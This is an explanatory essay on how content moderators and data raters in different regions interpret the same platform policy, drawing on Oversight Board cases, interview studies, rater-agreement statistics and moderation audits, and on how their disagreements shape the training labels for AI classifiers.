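# How moderators and raters in different regions apply the same written policy, and what AI models learn from it

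## Written policies, moderators and training labels

Companies that run social media platforms or build AI models write policies on what content they allow. Large companies usually want one policy to hold worldwide, and people in many countries apply it. Moderators use a platform's policy to decide what happens to live posts. Raters, whom many research papers call "annotators", judge material to produce data for training or testing models. Decisions by either group can become examples from which software learns to make the same decisions. This software includes classifiers, which sort content into allowed and forbidden, and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. If people in different regions read the same rule differently, the training data will contain those differences.

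*Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, describes how five moderators disagreed about the same Instagram post. The post was a series of pictures, each showing an Arabic word that people use to insult men they consider effeminate, and the caption explained that the aim was to reclaim the words. The first moderator took no action, the second removed the post as hate speech, the third restored it on appeal, the fourth removed it again after a new complaint, and the fifth upheld the removal. All five spoke fluent Arabic, but the Board did not report where they worked. Meta's policy banned slurs but made exceptions for people who use them about themselves in an empowering way or quote them to condemn them. The Board thought the exceptions plainly applied and called the removal a clear error.

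### From the rule to the training target

Meta's public policy at the time defined slurs as "words that are inherently offensive" and used as insulting labels for traits such as sexual orientation. Meta also has internal guidance on how to handle particular situations, which it keeps in English whatever language the moderators review. In its reply to the Oversight Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing Pictures of Derogatory Words* (2022), Meta defended this by saying that all reviewers are fluent in English, that a single version keeps enforcement uniform, and that translations would lag behind a constantly changing text. The Board objected that the guidance is often based on US-English language structures that may not apply to Arabic.

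Meta does allow local variation in its slur lists. It bans slurs everywhere but decides which words count as slurs separately for each market, which is a combination of countries and languages or dialects. Regional staff propose a word and collect at least 50 posts that contain it, and policy staff then review whether to list it. After the Board took up the Arabic post, Meta removed one of the disputed words from its "Arabic" list but kept it on the list for the Maghreb. Moderators in Jordan and Morocco could therefore disagree about that word while both following instructions.

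Moderators learn the rules in at least 80 hours of classes with a live instructor, then practice on a copy of the review system, according to Meta's *How review teams are trained*. Guidance can still fail to reach them. In the Oversight Board's *Ocalan's isolation* (2021), two moderators found a violation in a post that invited discussion of the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdish militant group PKK. Internal guidance allowed such discussion, but the company admitted to the Board that moderators could hardly find the document during normal review and that the reviewer in this case had no access to it.

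Software then routes each post to a queue by language and region. Meta says its Southern Cone queue, for example, takes Spanish-language posts from Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay, while a French post from Argentina goes to French-language reviewers. Moderators can escalate hard cases to subject experts, as Meta's *How review teams work* describes, but they do not record the reasons for their decisions. When the Oversight Board asked why three people had misjudged the Arabic post, Meta answered that it "did not speculate". *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters of research datasets also usually do not note which guideline they relied on, so nobody can later trace a label to a rule. The paper proposes recording the rule behind every label.

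The company then checks moderators' decisions against a "correct" answer supplied by someone at the company. Meta audits a random sample from all its review teams every week. It reported in *Why Claims of Bias in Our Content Review Process Are Wrong* (2023) that sites reviewing Ukrainian, Russian and other Central and Eastern European languages scored about as well as its other sites. Meta was responding to an accusation, and its scores measure how closely moderators match its own reading of the policy, so they stay high when auditors and moderators miss the same things.

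OpenAI's paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes how the company labelled data for a classifier of hateful, sexual, violent and similar content. For each category, auditors took 10 samples that raters had marked as violating and 10 that the current model had rated as probable violations. The auditors labelled these samples themselves, scored the raters against those labels as ground truth, and retrained raters category by category. Items on which raters and auditors disagreed went to calibration sessions, and staff then rewrote the instructions. For one subcategory, sexual acts that could be illegal in real life, OpenAI's definition followed US law most closely, and raters had to apply that definition wherever they lived.

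When several people judge the same item, the developer must decide how to record their verdicts. A majority label keeps only the verdict that most of them gave, and *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes this as current practice. A soft label keeps the share of people who gave each verdict, and developers can train models on those shares. If Meta had pooled its five verdicts on the Arabic post, the majority label would have been "violates" and the soft label 60% "violates", 40% "allowed". A model trained on the majority label would have learned the answer that Meta and the Board both later rejected. Even the 40% is hard to interpret, because the first moderator was responding to a complaint about nudity and may never have considered slurs.

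The verdicts from this process become the training target, the answer that training rewards a model for matching. Meta states that it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology. Presumably that includes wrong decisions that nobody caught, and the Arabic post was restored only because a Meta employee happened to notice it. Pooling verdicts from stricter and more lenient regions also shifts the learned norm, the line the trained model draws in practice between acceptable and unacceptable content. Meta reserves the most nuanced and high-stakes decisions for humans, according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*. If so, a growing share of new human verdicts will come from the cases on which people are most likely to disagree.

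### Why a written rule leaves room for judgment

Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says that two reviewers who see the same post should in theory always agree, but that judgments vary where policies are not prescriptive enough. On this view, the remedy is to write better policies. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to think that better drafting can never fully solve the problem.

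Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where whoever applies the rule has to make a decision that the words do not settle. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of rules open texture. He traced it both to the vagueness of language and to rule-makers' inability to foresee every combination of facts, which leaves their aims unsettled too. For example, people who banned cars to keep the park quiet have not yet decided how much quiet they would give up for a child in an electric toy car. Guides to interpretation, including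 a platform's internal guidance, reduce the uncertainty but cannot remove it, because they too consist of general words that need interpreting.

Hart also described two ways rule-makers can handle uncertainty about what a term covers. They can fix its meaning in advance, which makes decisions predictable but settles future cases before anyone knows the details, or they can leave the details to a body that knows the varying circumstances. Meta does some of each, using a single English guidance text for the first and regional slur lists for the second.

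The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's wording settles even the core cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of a working military truck that patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial in a park where vehicles are banned. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule applies to it without asking what the rule is for. Meta's staff faced a similar question over a cartoon that showed ethnic Serbs as rats driven out of the Croatian city of Knin. They first decided that the post broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not its letter. Later, while drafting an explanation for the Oversight Board, they decided that it broke the letter as well.

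In *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, Luu analysed the answers of 36,902 players of an online game based on Hart's rule and found 9,432 different sets of answers. The most common set accounted for 11.7% of players. The next two, at 8.5% and 6.5%, differed from each other only over a broken-down Second World War tank in a memorial, a case very similar to Fuller's truck. The players chose to take part and mostly came from one technology forum, Hacker News. Matching on every question is also a strict test. If people sided with the majority 90% of the time on each of 20 independent questions, only about 12% would give the full majority set. The results are therefore compatible with fairly high agreement on individual cases, although a platform that decides millions of cases would still face disagreements constantly.

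### Four causes of different verdicts

Open texture explains why careful, well-informed people can disagree, but plenty of disagreement has more ordinary causes, including errors such as a hurried or careless click. Markov and colleagues kept finding wrong labels despite clear instructions and audits. They split their dataset in two, trained a model on each half and used it to flag suspicious labels in the other half. If more than 30% of an audited sample of the flagged labels were wrong, raters relabelled all the flagged items.

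A separate problem is that moderators and raters sometimes lack the knowledge they need to apply a policy. The reviewer in the Öcalan case didn't have the relevant guidance, and others don't know a dialect or a piece of local history. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, mention raters outside the United States who register as American to earn higher pay and then misunderstand American expressions.

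Ambiguous wording probably influenced moderators in the Knin case. About 40 Croatian-speaking moderators left the cartoon up, which suggested to the Oversight Board that they thought the policy banned only explicit comparisons between Serbs and rats. The Board read the policy as covering implicit comparisons too, and asked Meta to state this in the rule.

Moderators may also disagree because their values differ. Two moderators who know the word, understand the caption and have the exception in front of them may still differ over how much harm a reclaimed slur does. People the Oversight Board consulted on the Arabic post made the related point that some audiences still hear a slur whatever the speaker intends.

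Zhang and colleagues suggest separating these causes by whether disagreement shrinks as raters get more context, expertise or time. Disagreement caused by error or missing knowledge does shrink, and correcting the verdict makes sense because the moderator would change it on seeing the slip or learning the fact. If the wording is ambiguous, the policy needs correcting. Until its owner chooses a reading, neither verdict is wrong, and retraining one region's staff to match another's sets policy without announcing it. When the disagreement comes from different values, nobody has made a mistake. A company may still insist on one verdict, which is much of the point of having a policy, but it is then overruling people. If it also deletes their answers, it loses evidence of how the public in that region would react to its rule.

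The four look identical in the data. A careless moderator and one with a considered objection may both enter "violates", and without recorded reasons nobody can tell the two labels apart afterwards. Regional differences make this harder because the people who best understand a local insult may also be the most offended by it.

### Prescriptive and descriptive rating

Whether disagreement between raters counts as a fault depends on what they were asked to do. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive rating, in which people must apply a given rule whatever they think of it, from descriptive rating, in which they give their own judgment. Disagreement in prescriptive rating suggests that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, while in descriptive rating it may be what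 the researcher wants to measure. A platform that trains a classifier to enforce its policy needs prescriptive data.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions matter by randomly splitting 60 raters into three groups of 20 and giving all of them the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time on average. The second had to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, but received only a short definition. They agreed no more often than the first group (72.5%), and seem to have fallen back on their own views. The third group applied detailed guidelines on hate speech and agreed 93.7% of the time. The experiment did not compare countries, but it suggests that a short public policy does little to standardise verdicts without the long internal guidance behind it.

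Much of the research on regional differences is descriptive, which limits what it shows about how moderators apply a written policy. If people in two countries give different answers when researchers ask how offensive a post is, their values or perceptions differ. Moderators in those countries would not necessarily apply a detailed policy differently, because good guidelines might remove most of the gap. But the gap might remain in cases the guidelines don't settle, where, as Röttger and colleagues accept, raters have only their personal judgment to go on.

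### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages of agreement flatter raters when most items are harmless, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for this. Take 100 posts and two hypothetical moderators, one in country A and one in country B:

| | B removes | B keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removes | 6 | 8 | 14 |
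| A keeps | 2 | 84 | 86 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 6 + 84 = 90 posts, so observed agreement is 0.90. Now suppose each had handed out the same number of removals at random. Both would remove a given post with probability 0.14 × 0.08, about 0.01, and both would keep it with probability 0.86 × 0.92, about 0.79. Chance alone would yield agreement of about 0.80. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the moderators achieved:

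κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.49 (before rounding the chance figure)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each moderator had removed half of the posts, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different shares of bad content are therefore hard to compare.

For larger groups of raters, researchers use a related measure called Fleiss' kappa. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, it was 0.78 with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for personal opinion and 0.15 with the short definition. If the percentages measure agreement between pairs of raters, the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the personal-opinion group, only about 7 percentage points below the actual 73.9%. Professionals do not always agree much more than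 this. Sang and Stanton cite a kappa of 0.46 for comments that two expert moderators had labelled.

Kappa measures agreement, not correctness. The 40 or so moderators in the Knin case agreed with one another and, in the Board's view, were all wrong; a soft label made from their verdicts would have been just as wrong as a majority label. Kappa also doesn't show which moderator is stricter. In the table, 8 of the 10 disputed posts were removed only by the moderator in country A. This could mean that moderators in A read the policy more strictly, or only that this one moderator is strict. To find out which, a researcher needs several moderators in each country and has to check whether they disagree more with moderators in the other country than with their own colleagues.

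## What moderators and platform staff say about applying one policy in many regions

Platforms could run that comparison with their own staff, but they publish little of what they know about moderation, and confidentiality agreements discourage moderators from talking. Much of the outside evidence comes from moderators and policy staff who agreed to interviews anyway. From late 2023 to 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit in Washington, studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua (a group of Indigenous Andean languages). All four have millions of speakers but little good data for training AI models.

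*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four cases. The researchers interviewed 69 people, including moderators, company policy staff, digital rights advocates and content creators. They also ran focus groups in the Maghreb, held roundtables with 39 language technology specialists, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries.

In the survey, 41% of respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. The share was 58% among Tamil users, 42% among Quechua users, 41% among Maghrebi Arabic users and 22% among Kiswahili users. These figures don't measure how often platforms remove posts. Local partner organisations, some of which campaign on digital rights, circulated the survey, so it may have reached many people with a grievance. People who post more also have more chances to lose a post. Nobody checked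 the posts against the policies, so the survey can't separate wrongful removals from correct ones.

The interviews are better evidence of why moderators make particular decisions than of how error rates differ between countries. A moderator can explain why she removed a post, or how a badly translated rule made her leave one up. But she knows mainly her own queue, so she can't say how often moderators in her country make mistakes compared with moderators elsewhere. Estimating that requires audits of what platforms removed and left up.

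### Why companies prefer one policy

Elswah and colleagues classify Meta, X and YouTube as taking a global approach, with one policy for all users, and TikTok, Reddit, Quora and the Indian company ShareChat as taking a local approach, with some rules tailored to regions or countries. The division is rough, because companies with a global approach still make temporary exceptions for elections and crises, and Meta's slur lists vary by market.

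Company representatives gave Elswah and colleagues several reasons for using a single policy. It is practical for a platform that handles millions or billions of posts, and it treats people who post about the same news event alike wherever they live. When a government wants critics silenced, the company can reply that its rules do not allow outside edits. Policy staff also find mistakes more easily when they have only one text to check against, and moderators agreed that one policy with one set of interpretations was easier to learn.

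In CDT's *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), a former policy employee said it is simpler to take the strictest version of a policy that regulation in a major market such as Europe requires and apply it everywhere. *Regional Considerations*, training material from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, similarly says that large platforms often align their global policies with the strictest rules in their major markets, provided this causes no controversy elsewhere. For example, many platforms exclude children under 13 worldwide because of American and European privacy law.

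A uniform policy can reflect the assumptions of a few countries. A former Meta employee told CDT that staff had compiled the company's list of dangerous organisations by combining American, EU and British government lists, and that any bias came from those lists. Tamil users complained that platforms left up caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not mention caste. *How to Moderate Cleavage on Social Media?* (Elswah, 2024) gives the example of the Zulu reed dance, an annual ceremony in South Africa at which women dance bare-breasted. The ceremony is acceptable where it takes place, but footage of it breaks many companies' nudity rules.

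It is also unclear whether uniform rules keep governments from influencing enforcement, a question Elswah and colleagues leave open. One of their interviews suggests that they do not. A policy lead at an American company described a "coverage model" in which the team considered tailoring enforcement to a particular language only during a crisis or under government pressure. If other companies work this way, governments are among the few parties that can get enforcement tailored locally.

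Moderators in the Maghreb said they had to approve images that an American platform's policy allowed but that were immodest by local standards. They followed the policy against their own view, as prescriptive rating requires. Their account suggests that moderators don't always enforce the norms they grew up with.

### TikTok's regional rules

TikTok moderators described a very different system. The company divided the Middle East and North Africa into three sub-regions: MENA 1 (Lebanon, Egypt, Palestine and Syria), MENA 2 (Sudan, Yemen and the Gulf) and MENA 3 (Tunisia, Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania and Libya). It later merged the first two. Moderators worked on one or more sub-regions, each with its own slur list, policies and cultural rules. They would remove a video of a woman in short sleeves if it came from a Gulf country but keep it if it came from Tunisia. In East Africa, Kenyan users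 could post videos about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but moderators had to remove such videos from Tanzania.

A moderator who reviewed Arabic content for a TikTok contractor told Elswah that he had to measure how many centimetres of cleavage a video showed. Whether the video stayed up then depended on where it came from. A rule in centimetres fixes a term's meaning in advance, as Hart described, so it should leave moderators little to argue about, though they still have to remember each country's threshold.

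TikTok moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they often forgot which interpretation of a policy went with which region, and some were still mixing them up during the interviews. The policies were unclear enough that experienced moderators wrote their own list of interpretations to explain them to new staff. A moderator who helped maintain the slur spreadsheet and notes on the policies told CDT that "they always had different interpretations" and that the team was trying to keep up. Because some new moderators learned the rules through their colleagues' list, moderators in an office with a different list could have read the same rules differently.

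Because regional rules depend on where a video comes from, a moderator in Tunis can correctly remove a video from Kuwait and keep an identical one from Algiers. Anyone who later pools these verdicts without noting which rule applied will mistake the difference for inconsistency.

TikTok has acknowledged for years, in general terms, that it has regional rules. In its *Community Principles* (2023), the company promises to "adopt regional applications of our guidelines" so that it does not impose one region's values on another, while keeping to a baseline of internationally recognised human rights. It also promises to be open about when it puts local context ahead of consistency. In *Protection for children in Jersey, Channel Islands, from ‘online harms’* (2025), a letter to a parliamentary panel in Jersey, the company wrote that its rules are "set at a global level" but that it takes a local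 approach to enforcing them. Grover (2025), TikTok's head of trust and safety, announced in *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines* that a new version of the guidelines would explain more about how policies apply in different regions.

That version took effect in September 2025, and its text appears in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). The rules ban insults to religion and the desecration of religious symbols "in some regions", and let licensed medical businesses market certain health products "in some regions". Neither passage names the regions, so a user in Amman or Nairobi cannot tell whether an insult to religion breaks the rules there. In the same filing, TikTok says it works to apply its rules consistently in more than 70 languages. Regional rules are compatible with that aim if consistency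 means giving the same verdict under the same regional rule, but users may well expect the same verdict everywhere.

TikTok's documents confirm that regional rules exist. The detail about sleeves comes from moderators, and the story about centimetres comes from just one of them, although it appears in both Elswah's essay and the later four-language study. The Maghreb interviews date from 2024, and TikTok has rewritten its guidelines since. Too Long Didn't Read, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *Community Guidelines* (2026) that TikTok announced it would replace the 2025 text on September 24, 2026.

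### Moderators who judge other countries' content

Under either approach, moderators often review posts from countries other than their own. Moderators at TikTok and Meta told CDT that they received Arabic content from any country, regardless of which dialect they spoke themselves. That range is much broader than Meta's Spanish-language queue for the Southern Cone. In East Africa, contractors hire mostly local people to avoid visa problems, so Kenyans do most of the Kiswahili work, including posts from Tanzania. They also review English posts from the United States, Britain and Canada. Quechua moderators handle Spanish posts from across South America.

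One Arabic-speaking moderator blamed most of the team's errors on not understanding the language. That is one person's impression, but other evidence makes it plausible. Arab News' *TikTok moderators struggle to assess content in Arabic and Hebrew* (2023) relayed a report that TikTok had removed a button for flagging posts as being in a foreign language. Some moderators then struggled to assess posts about Israel and Palestine. In the Tamil case, moderators reviewed posts that software had translated into English, and nobody told them what the original language was. Such mistakes come from missing knowledge and complicate any comparison between languages. If Tunisians review Gulf posts, an unusual removal rate for those posts is weak evidence of how people in the Gulf read the policy.

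Policies also lose meaning in translation. Former Quechua moderators described applying a policy translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. Some of the words and concepts it used to identify offensive speech had no relevance in Quechua. Conversely, some Quechua insults had no Spanish equivalent, so no rule clearly covered them and they stayed up, even though the moderators recognised the harm. If a mistranslated rule names an offence that doesn't exist in the moderator's language, the moderator has to choose the nearest local equivalent and may rely on personal or local norms to do so. Moderators had little power to get the policy changed in either case, even when they were the company's main experts on the language.

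JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, avoids part of this problem by assigning moderators to content in their native language and judging that content by the norms of each country. Elswah and colleagues found that its users were largely satisfied. But JamiiForums relies mainly on human moderators, which would be much harder for a platform with a billion users than for one with about three million, as JamiiForums has.

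### Indian moderators and the explanation from culture

Indian contractors moderate content for many foreign platforms, and some of their clients have blamed Indian culture for bad decisions. Sabrina Ahmad collected several of these complaints in *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator* (2019). In one, an interviewee told Sarah Roberts, a UCLA professor who studies commercial moderation, that Indian moderators kept removing pictures of people in bikinis although the guidelines permitted them. The interviewee concluded that a policy based on American or Western European culture did not work in India. In 2016, an American former YouTube moderator said that the company's Indian team had left up a video of schoolboys fighting. YouTube banned footage of fighting minors, but the team had taken the boys for adults.

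Ahmad spent a year interviewing Indian moderators, managers at the firms that employ them, and policy specialists at the American platforms that hire those firms. The Indian firms try to train their staff to set aside local assumptions. One manager described three weeks of compulsory training in which instructors teach the client's culture, including its regions, technology and accents. A moderator mentioned 80 to 90 pages of guidelines and a daily quality report. Ahmad found that this training and oversight were enough for most requests but sometimes failed for sexual content. An employee of a large video platform said the platform had dropped its India team because the team treated clothed women as too sexual.

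Ahmad nevertheless argues that culture is mostly a scapegoat. The policies confuse even Americans, who also disagree about what counts as hate speech. Clients blame Indian moderators' mistakes on culture, while critics blame moderators' mistakes in general on complicated guidelines or poor training. Some of those who blame culture also have a commercial interest, since American moderation firms have advertised against Indian competitors with the slogan "Outsource to Iowa. Not India."

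The double standard is a fair objection, but Ahmad's interviews are not enough to support her conclusion that the allegations are "largely unsupported." The employee who described the India team's removal was her own interviewee, and she grants that training on sexual content fell short. Finding out whether Indian moderators apply these rules differently would require giving moderators in both countries the same pictures and guidelines. In the anecdotes, Indian staff were stricter than the policy on bikinis but more lenient on the fight. Their mistake about the fight concerned the boys' ages rather than whether children's fights belong on YouTube. If culture played a part in that mistake, it was probably because the moderators were unfamiliar with what foreign schoolboys look like.

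People who have worked on policy share Ahmad's view that the rules themselves are part of the problem. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held six online workshops in the summer of 2022 with 33 specialists from technology companies, universities and nonprofits. The participants thought that good moderation should be both consistent and attentive to context, but that trying to write one policy for the whole world had produced vague, Western-centred rules. In their view, companies that try to look impartial end up with wording too imprecise to enforce at scale. Blackwell recruited partly through personal contacts, and most participants were Western and highly educated. Roberts also took part, so the workshops are not fully independent of the earlier research. The workshops show that insiders recognise the problem, but they included few of the outsourced moderators who deal with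 it.

### Speed, scores and the easiest decision

Working conditions are another explanation for bad decisions by Indian moderators. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India in depth for *To let content be or not be* (2025). The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that these moderators reviewed posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, typically about 1,500 in an eight-hour shift. That leaves about 19 seconds per post without breaks. Their employers also expected at least 95% accuracy.

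The researchers watched by screen share as some of the moderators worked. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025) describes a moderator for an Indian platform who could remove a post or end a live stream in two steps but needed four to make something less visible. To save time, she skipped items that called for reduced visibility, such as impersonations, and they stayed up until somebody else dealt with them. According to the university, the same difference in steps led moderators on some platforms to remove posts that they should only have demoted. Both outcomes resulted from the extra steps, not from how moderators interpreted the policy.

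Moderators also condensed long guidelines into private lists of dos and don'ts that they could remember. Like the interpretation list at TikTok, these lists are unofficial guides to applying the policy, but each moderator may have a different one. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the lists favoured clear-cut violations. A moderator using such a list will probably handle an obvious slur correctly and do worse on irony or reclaimed words.

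Quality scores, by contrast, draw moderators away from their own norms and towards the company's reading of the policy, at least when they know what that reading is. The Arabic-speaking moderators whom CDT interviewed earned the equivalent of $400 to $600 a month, plus up to $100 for meeting targets. Their employers assessed them on volume, speed and accuracy, and a mistake could reduce their pay or get them fired. When an auditor decides what counts as accurate, the safest strategy is to predict the auditor's verdict. Short time limits weaken the effect of quality scores, because nobody can look up a regional exception in 90 pages of rules within 19 seconds. Moderators then have to rely on habit or first impressions, and local norms could influence both.

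Moderators report very different workloads. One TikTok moderator told CDT they reviewed about 170 videos a day, with 20 seconds to a minute for each, while others reported 700 to 1,000 tickets. Some of the difference must come from their doing different jobs, but with reports this varied, a few interviews can't establish a typical workload, let alone an error rate.

Bad working conditions alone also don't explain regional differences, because if moderators in India, Kenya and Tunisia are all rushed, they will all make mistakes. A gap between regions appears only if the pressure, the tools or the material differ. The material does differ, because a post from an unfamiliar country takes longer to understand. Given the same 19 seconds for each, a moderator in India will judge an American joke less accurately than an Indian one. A client who sees only the wrong decision could easily attribute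 it to Indian culture.

Some of these hurried decisions are used to train software. TikTok says its human moderators give feedback to its machine learning models, and Grover wrote in August 2025 that automation accounted for over 85% of the content the company removed for breaking its guidelines. One moderator in India had instructions to remove every word that her software highlighted in yellow on a profile, and Chatterjee and colleagues watched her do so without considering the context. If a company trains its software on decisions like hers, the training data labels the software's own guesses as human judgment.

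## Audits of what platforms removed and left up

A moderation auditor collects posts, judges them again under the platform's policy and compares the results with what the platform did. The choice of posts limits which mistakes the audit can find. Deleted posts can reveal wrongful removals, but finding violations that the platform missed requires posts that it left up.

Moderation decisions can be inconsistent without any regional difference, as the American news organisation ProPublica showed in 2017. It collected more than 900 posts from Facebook users who thought the company had misapplied its hate speech rules. When ProPublica asked Facebook to explain 49 of these decisions, the company admitted that 22 were wrong. For example, reviewers had left up an English-language picture saying that the only good Muslim was a dead one, but removed an English comment that wished death on Muslims.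 Because users had picked out decisions they objected to, these figures can't be used to estimate Facebook's overall error rate, but they fit Ahmad's warning against blaming culture too quickly.

### Deleted Arabic posts from 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to fighting between Israel and Hamas, and many Arab users accused Facebook of deleting posts that supported Palestinians. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) examined whether such posts had broken the rules. The researchers asked users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted and kept the 448 that included the full text. About 82% of these concerned the conflict. As a rough check that the submissions were genuine, the researchers published ten of them from a new account, which Facebook banned the next day.

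Ten raters from Arab countries judged whether each post broke any of Facebook's standards, which the researchers had condensed into short definitions in Arabic. The raters were told to set their own opinion aside for this question, and then said whether they personally thought the post should be removed. The researchers did not mention Facebook or that anyone had deleted the posts. They also mixed in 50 clear-cut test posts and excluded raters who got more than a fifth of them wrong.

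Raters found no violation in 59.4% of the 4,480 judgments they made under the standards. When they gave their own opinion, they opposed removal in 71.2% of judgments. For 53% of the posts, at least seven of the ten raters found no violation, and for 33%, at least seven found one. No rater found a violation in 28% of the posts.

Users chose which posts to submit, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for Facebook's Arabic moderation. The survey spread from one researcher's Facebook account, which had about 10,000 followers, during a public campaign against the company. Among the people who submitted posts, 93% called Facebook "highly biased". Such people are more likely to send in a removal that outraged them than one they accepted, so the share of wrongful removals among all deleted Arabic posts may well be lower. The collection also contains few posts from the people at the centre of the dispute,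 with only 4% coming from Palestine and 44% from Egypt.

Comparisons within the collection are more reliable, because the same raters judged posts on different topics. They often agreed with Facebook about hateful posts, including attacks on Jews, Indians and Arab atheists. Some said a post broke the standards even though they would have kept it themselves. They mostly disagreed with Facebook about posts that supported Palestinians, armed groups such as Hamas or those groups' leaders. One deleted post was a prayer for God's mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and none of the ten raters personally wanted it removed.

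The reason for their disagreement is unclear. Facebook prohibited praise for anyone on its unpublished list of dangerous individuals, but the raters had only a brief definition that mentioned praising people engaged in terrorism. They may have thought that a prayer for a dead man isn't praise, or they may not have known that Yassin counted as dangerous. Arab moderators with the list and Facebook's internal guidance might have removed the post. The study therefore compares Facebook's enforcement with how Arab readers interpret its published rules, rather than comparing moderators in different regions. It also had no raters from outside the Arab world, and Magdy and colleagues accept that Western users might have objected to the same removals.

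Fleiss' kappa was 0.522 when raters applied the standards and 0.366 when they gave their own opinion. The standards seem to have helped raters agree, but probably by less than the difference in kappa suggests. Raters saw violations in 40.6% of judgments, so two of them would agree by chance about 52% of the time. They personally favoured removal in only 28.8%, which raises chance agreement to about 59%. If the kappas describe these yes-or-no verdicts, pairs of raters agreed about 77% of the time under the standards and 74% of the time on their own opinion. This difference is closer to the effect of the short definition that Röttger and colleagues tested than to the effect of their detailed guidelines.

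### One day of tweets in eight languages

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) avoided self-selection by starting from all public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. They sampled 540,000 tweets from eight languages and from four countries where English was the main language on Twitter. Three trained native speakers judged each tweet under Twitter's own hateful conduct policy, so the rating was prescriptive. The researchers used the majority label, and the lead author checked every tweet that at least one rater had called hateful. Agreement was moderate, with an overall kappa of 0.50, ranging from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish.

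Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. The random samples for the eight languages contained 706 hateful tweets, of which 144, or 20.4%, had disappeared. That figure probably overstates Twitter's enforcement, because it may include tweets that users deleted themselves, which the researchers could not tell apart from tweets Twitter deleted. Twitter had clearly acted in the case of 8.6% of the hateful tweets, because it had suspended the accounts that posted them. Ordinary tweets also disappear for many reasons. After adjusting for language and a few features of the tweets, the researchers found that hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than others.

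| Language | Hateful tweets in sample | Gone after five months | Gone because Twitter suspended the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 76 | 22.4% | 13.2% |
| English | 58 | 25.9% | 12.1% |
| French | 181 | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| German | 74 | 16.2% | 9.5% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24.3% | 16.2% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Spanish | 97 | 17.5% | 6.2% |
| Turkish | 151 | 23.2% | 4.6% |

Moderation looks far more lenient in Portuguese than in English, but the Portuguese removal rate is based on 3 removals out of 32 tweets. Two more removals would have brought it close to the German rate.

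The raw percentages are also hard to compare across languages because Twitter suspended 27% of all Arabic-language accounts in the sample but only 2% of Spanish-language ones. Arabic accounts that had posted a hateful tweet were less likely to be suspended (12%) than other Arabic accounts, presumably because Twitter was mainly pursuing spam. Tonneau and colleagues therefore tested whether being hateful raised a tweet's chance of disappearing more in some languages than in others.

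The main test found no significant difference between languages (p = 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce variation at least this large about 15% of the time). But there were so few hateful tweets per language that the test could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 18 to 26 percentage points from English. It could easily have missed a ten-point gap, which would matter a great deal to users.

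Two other tests did find differences. One also accounted for scams and adult content, which raters had labelled in a third of the random sample (p = 0.034). The other looked at account suspensions instead of missing tweets (p < 0.001). No single language stood out in either test once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The audit shows that most hateful tweets stayed up in all eight languages, but not whether Twitter was moderately stricter in some of them.

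After five months, 19% of the hateful tweets from India had disappeared, compared with 15% from the United States, 10% from Kenya and 8% from Nigeria. This variation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.09). The researchers relied on the locations in users' profiles, which identified a country for only about a quarter of users.

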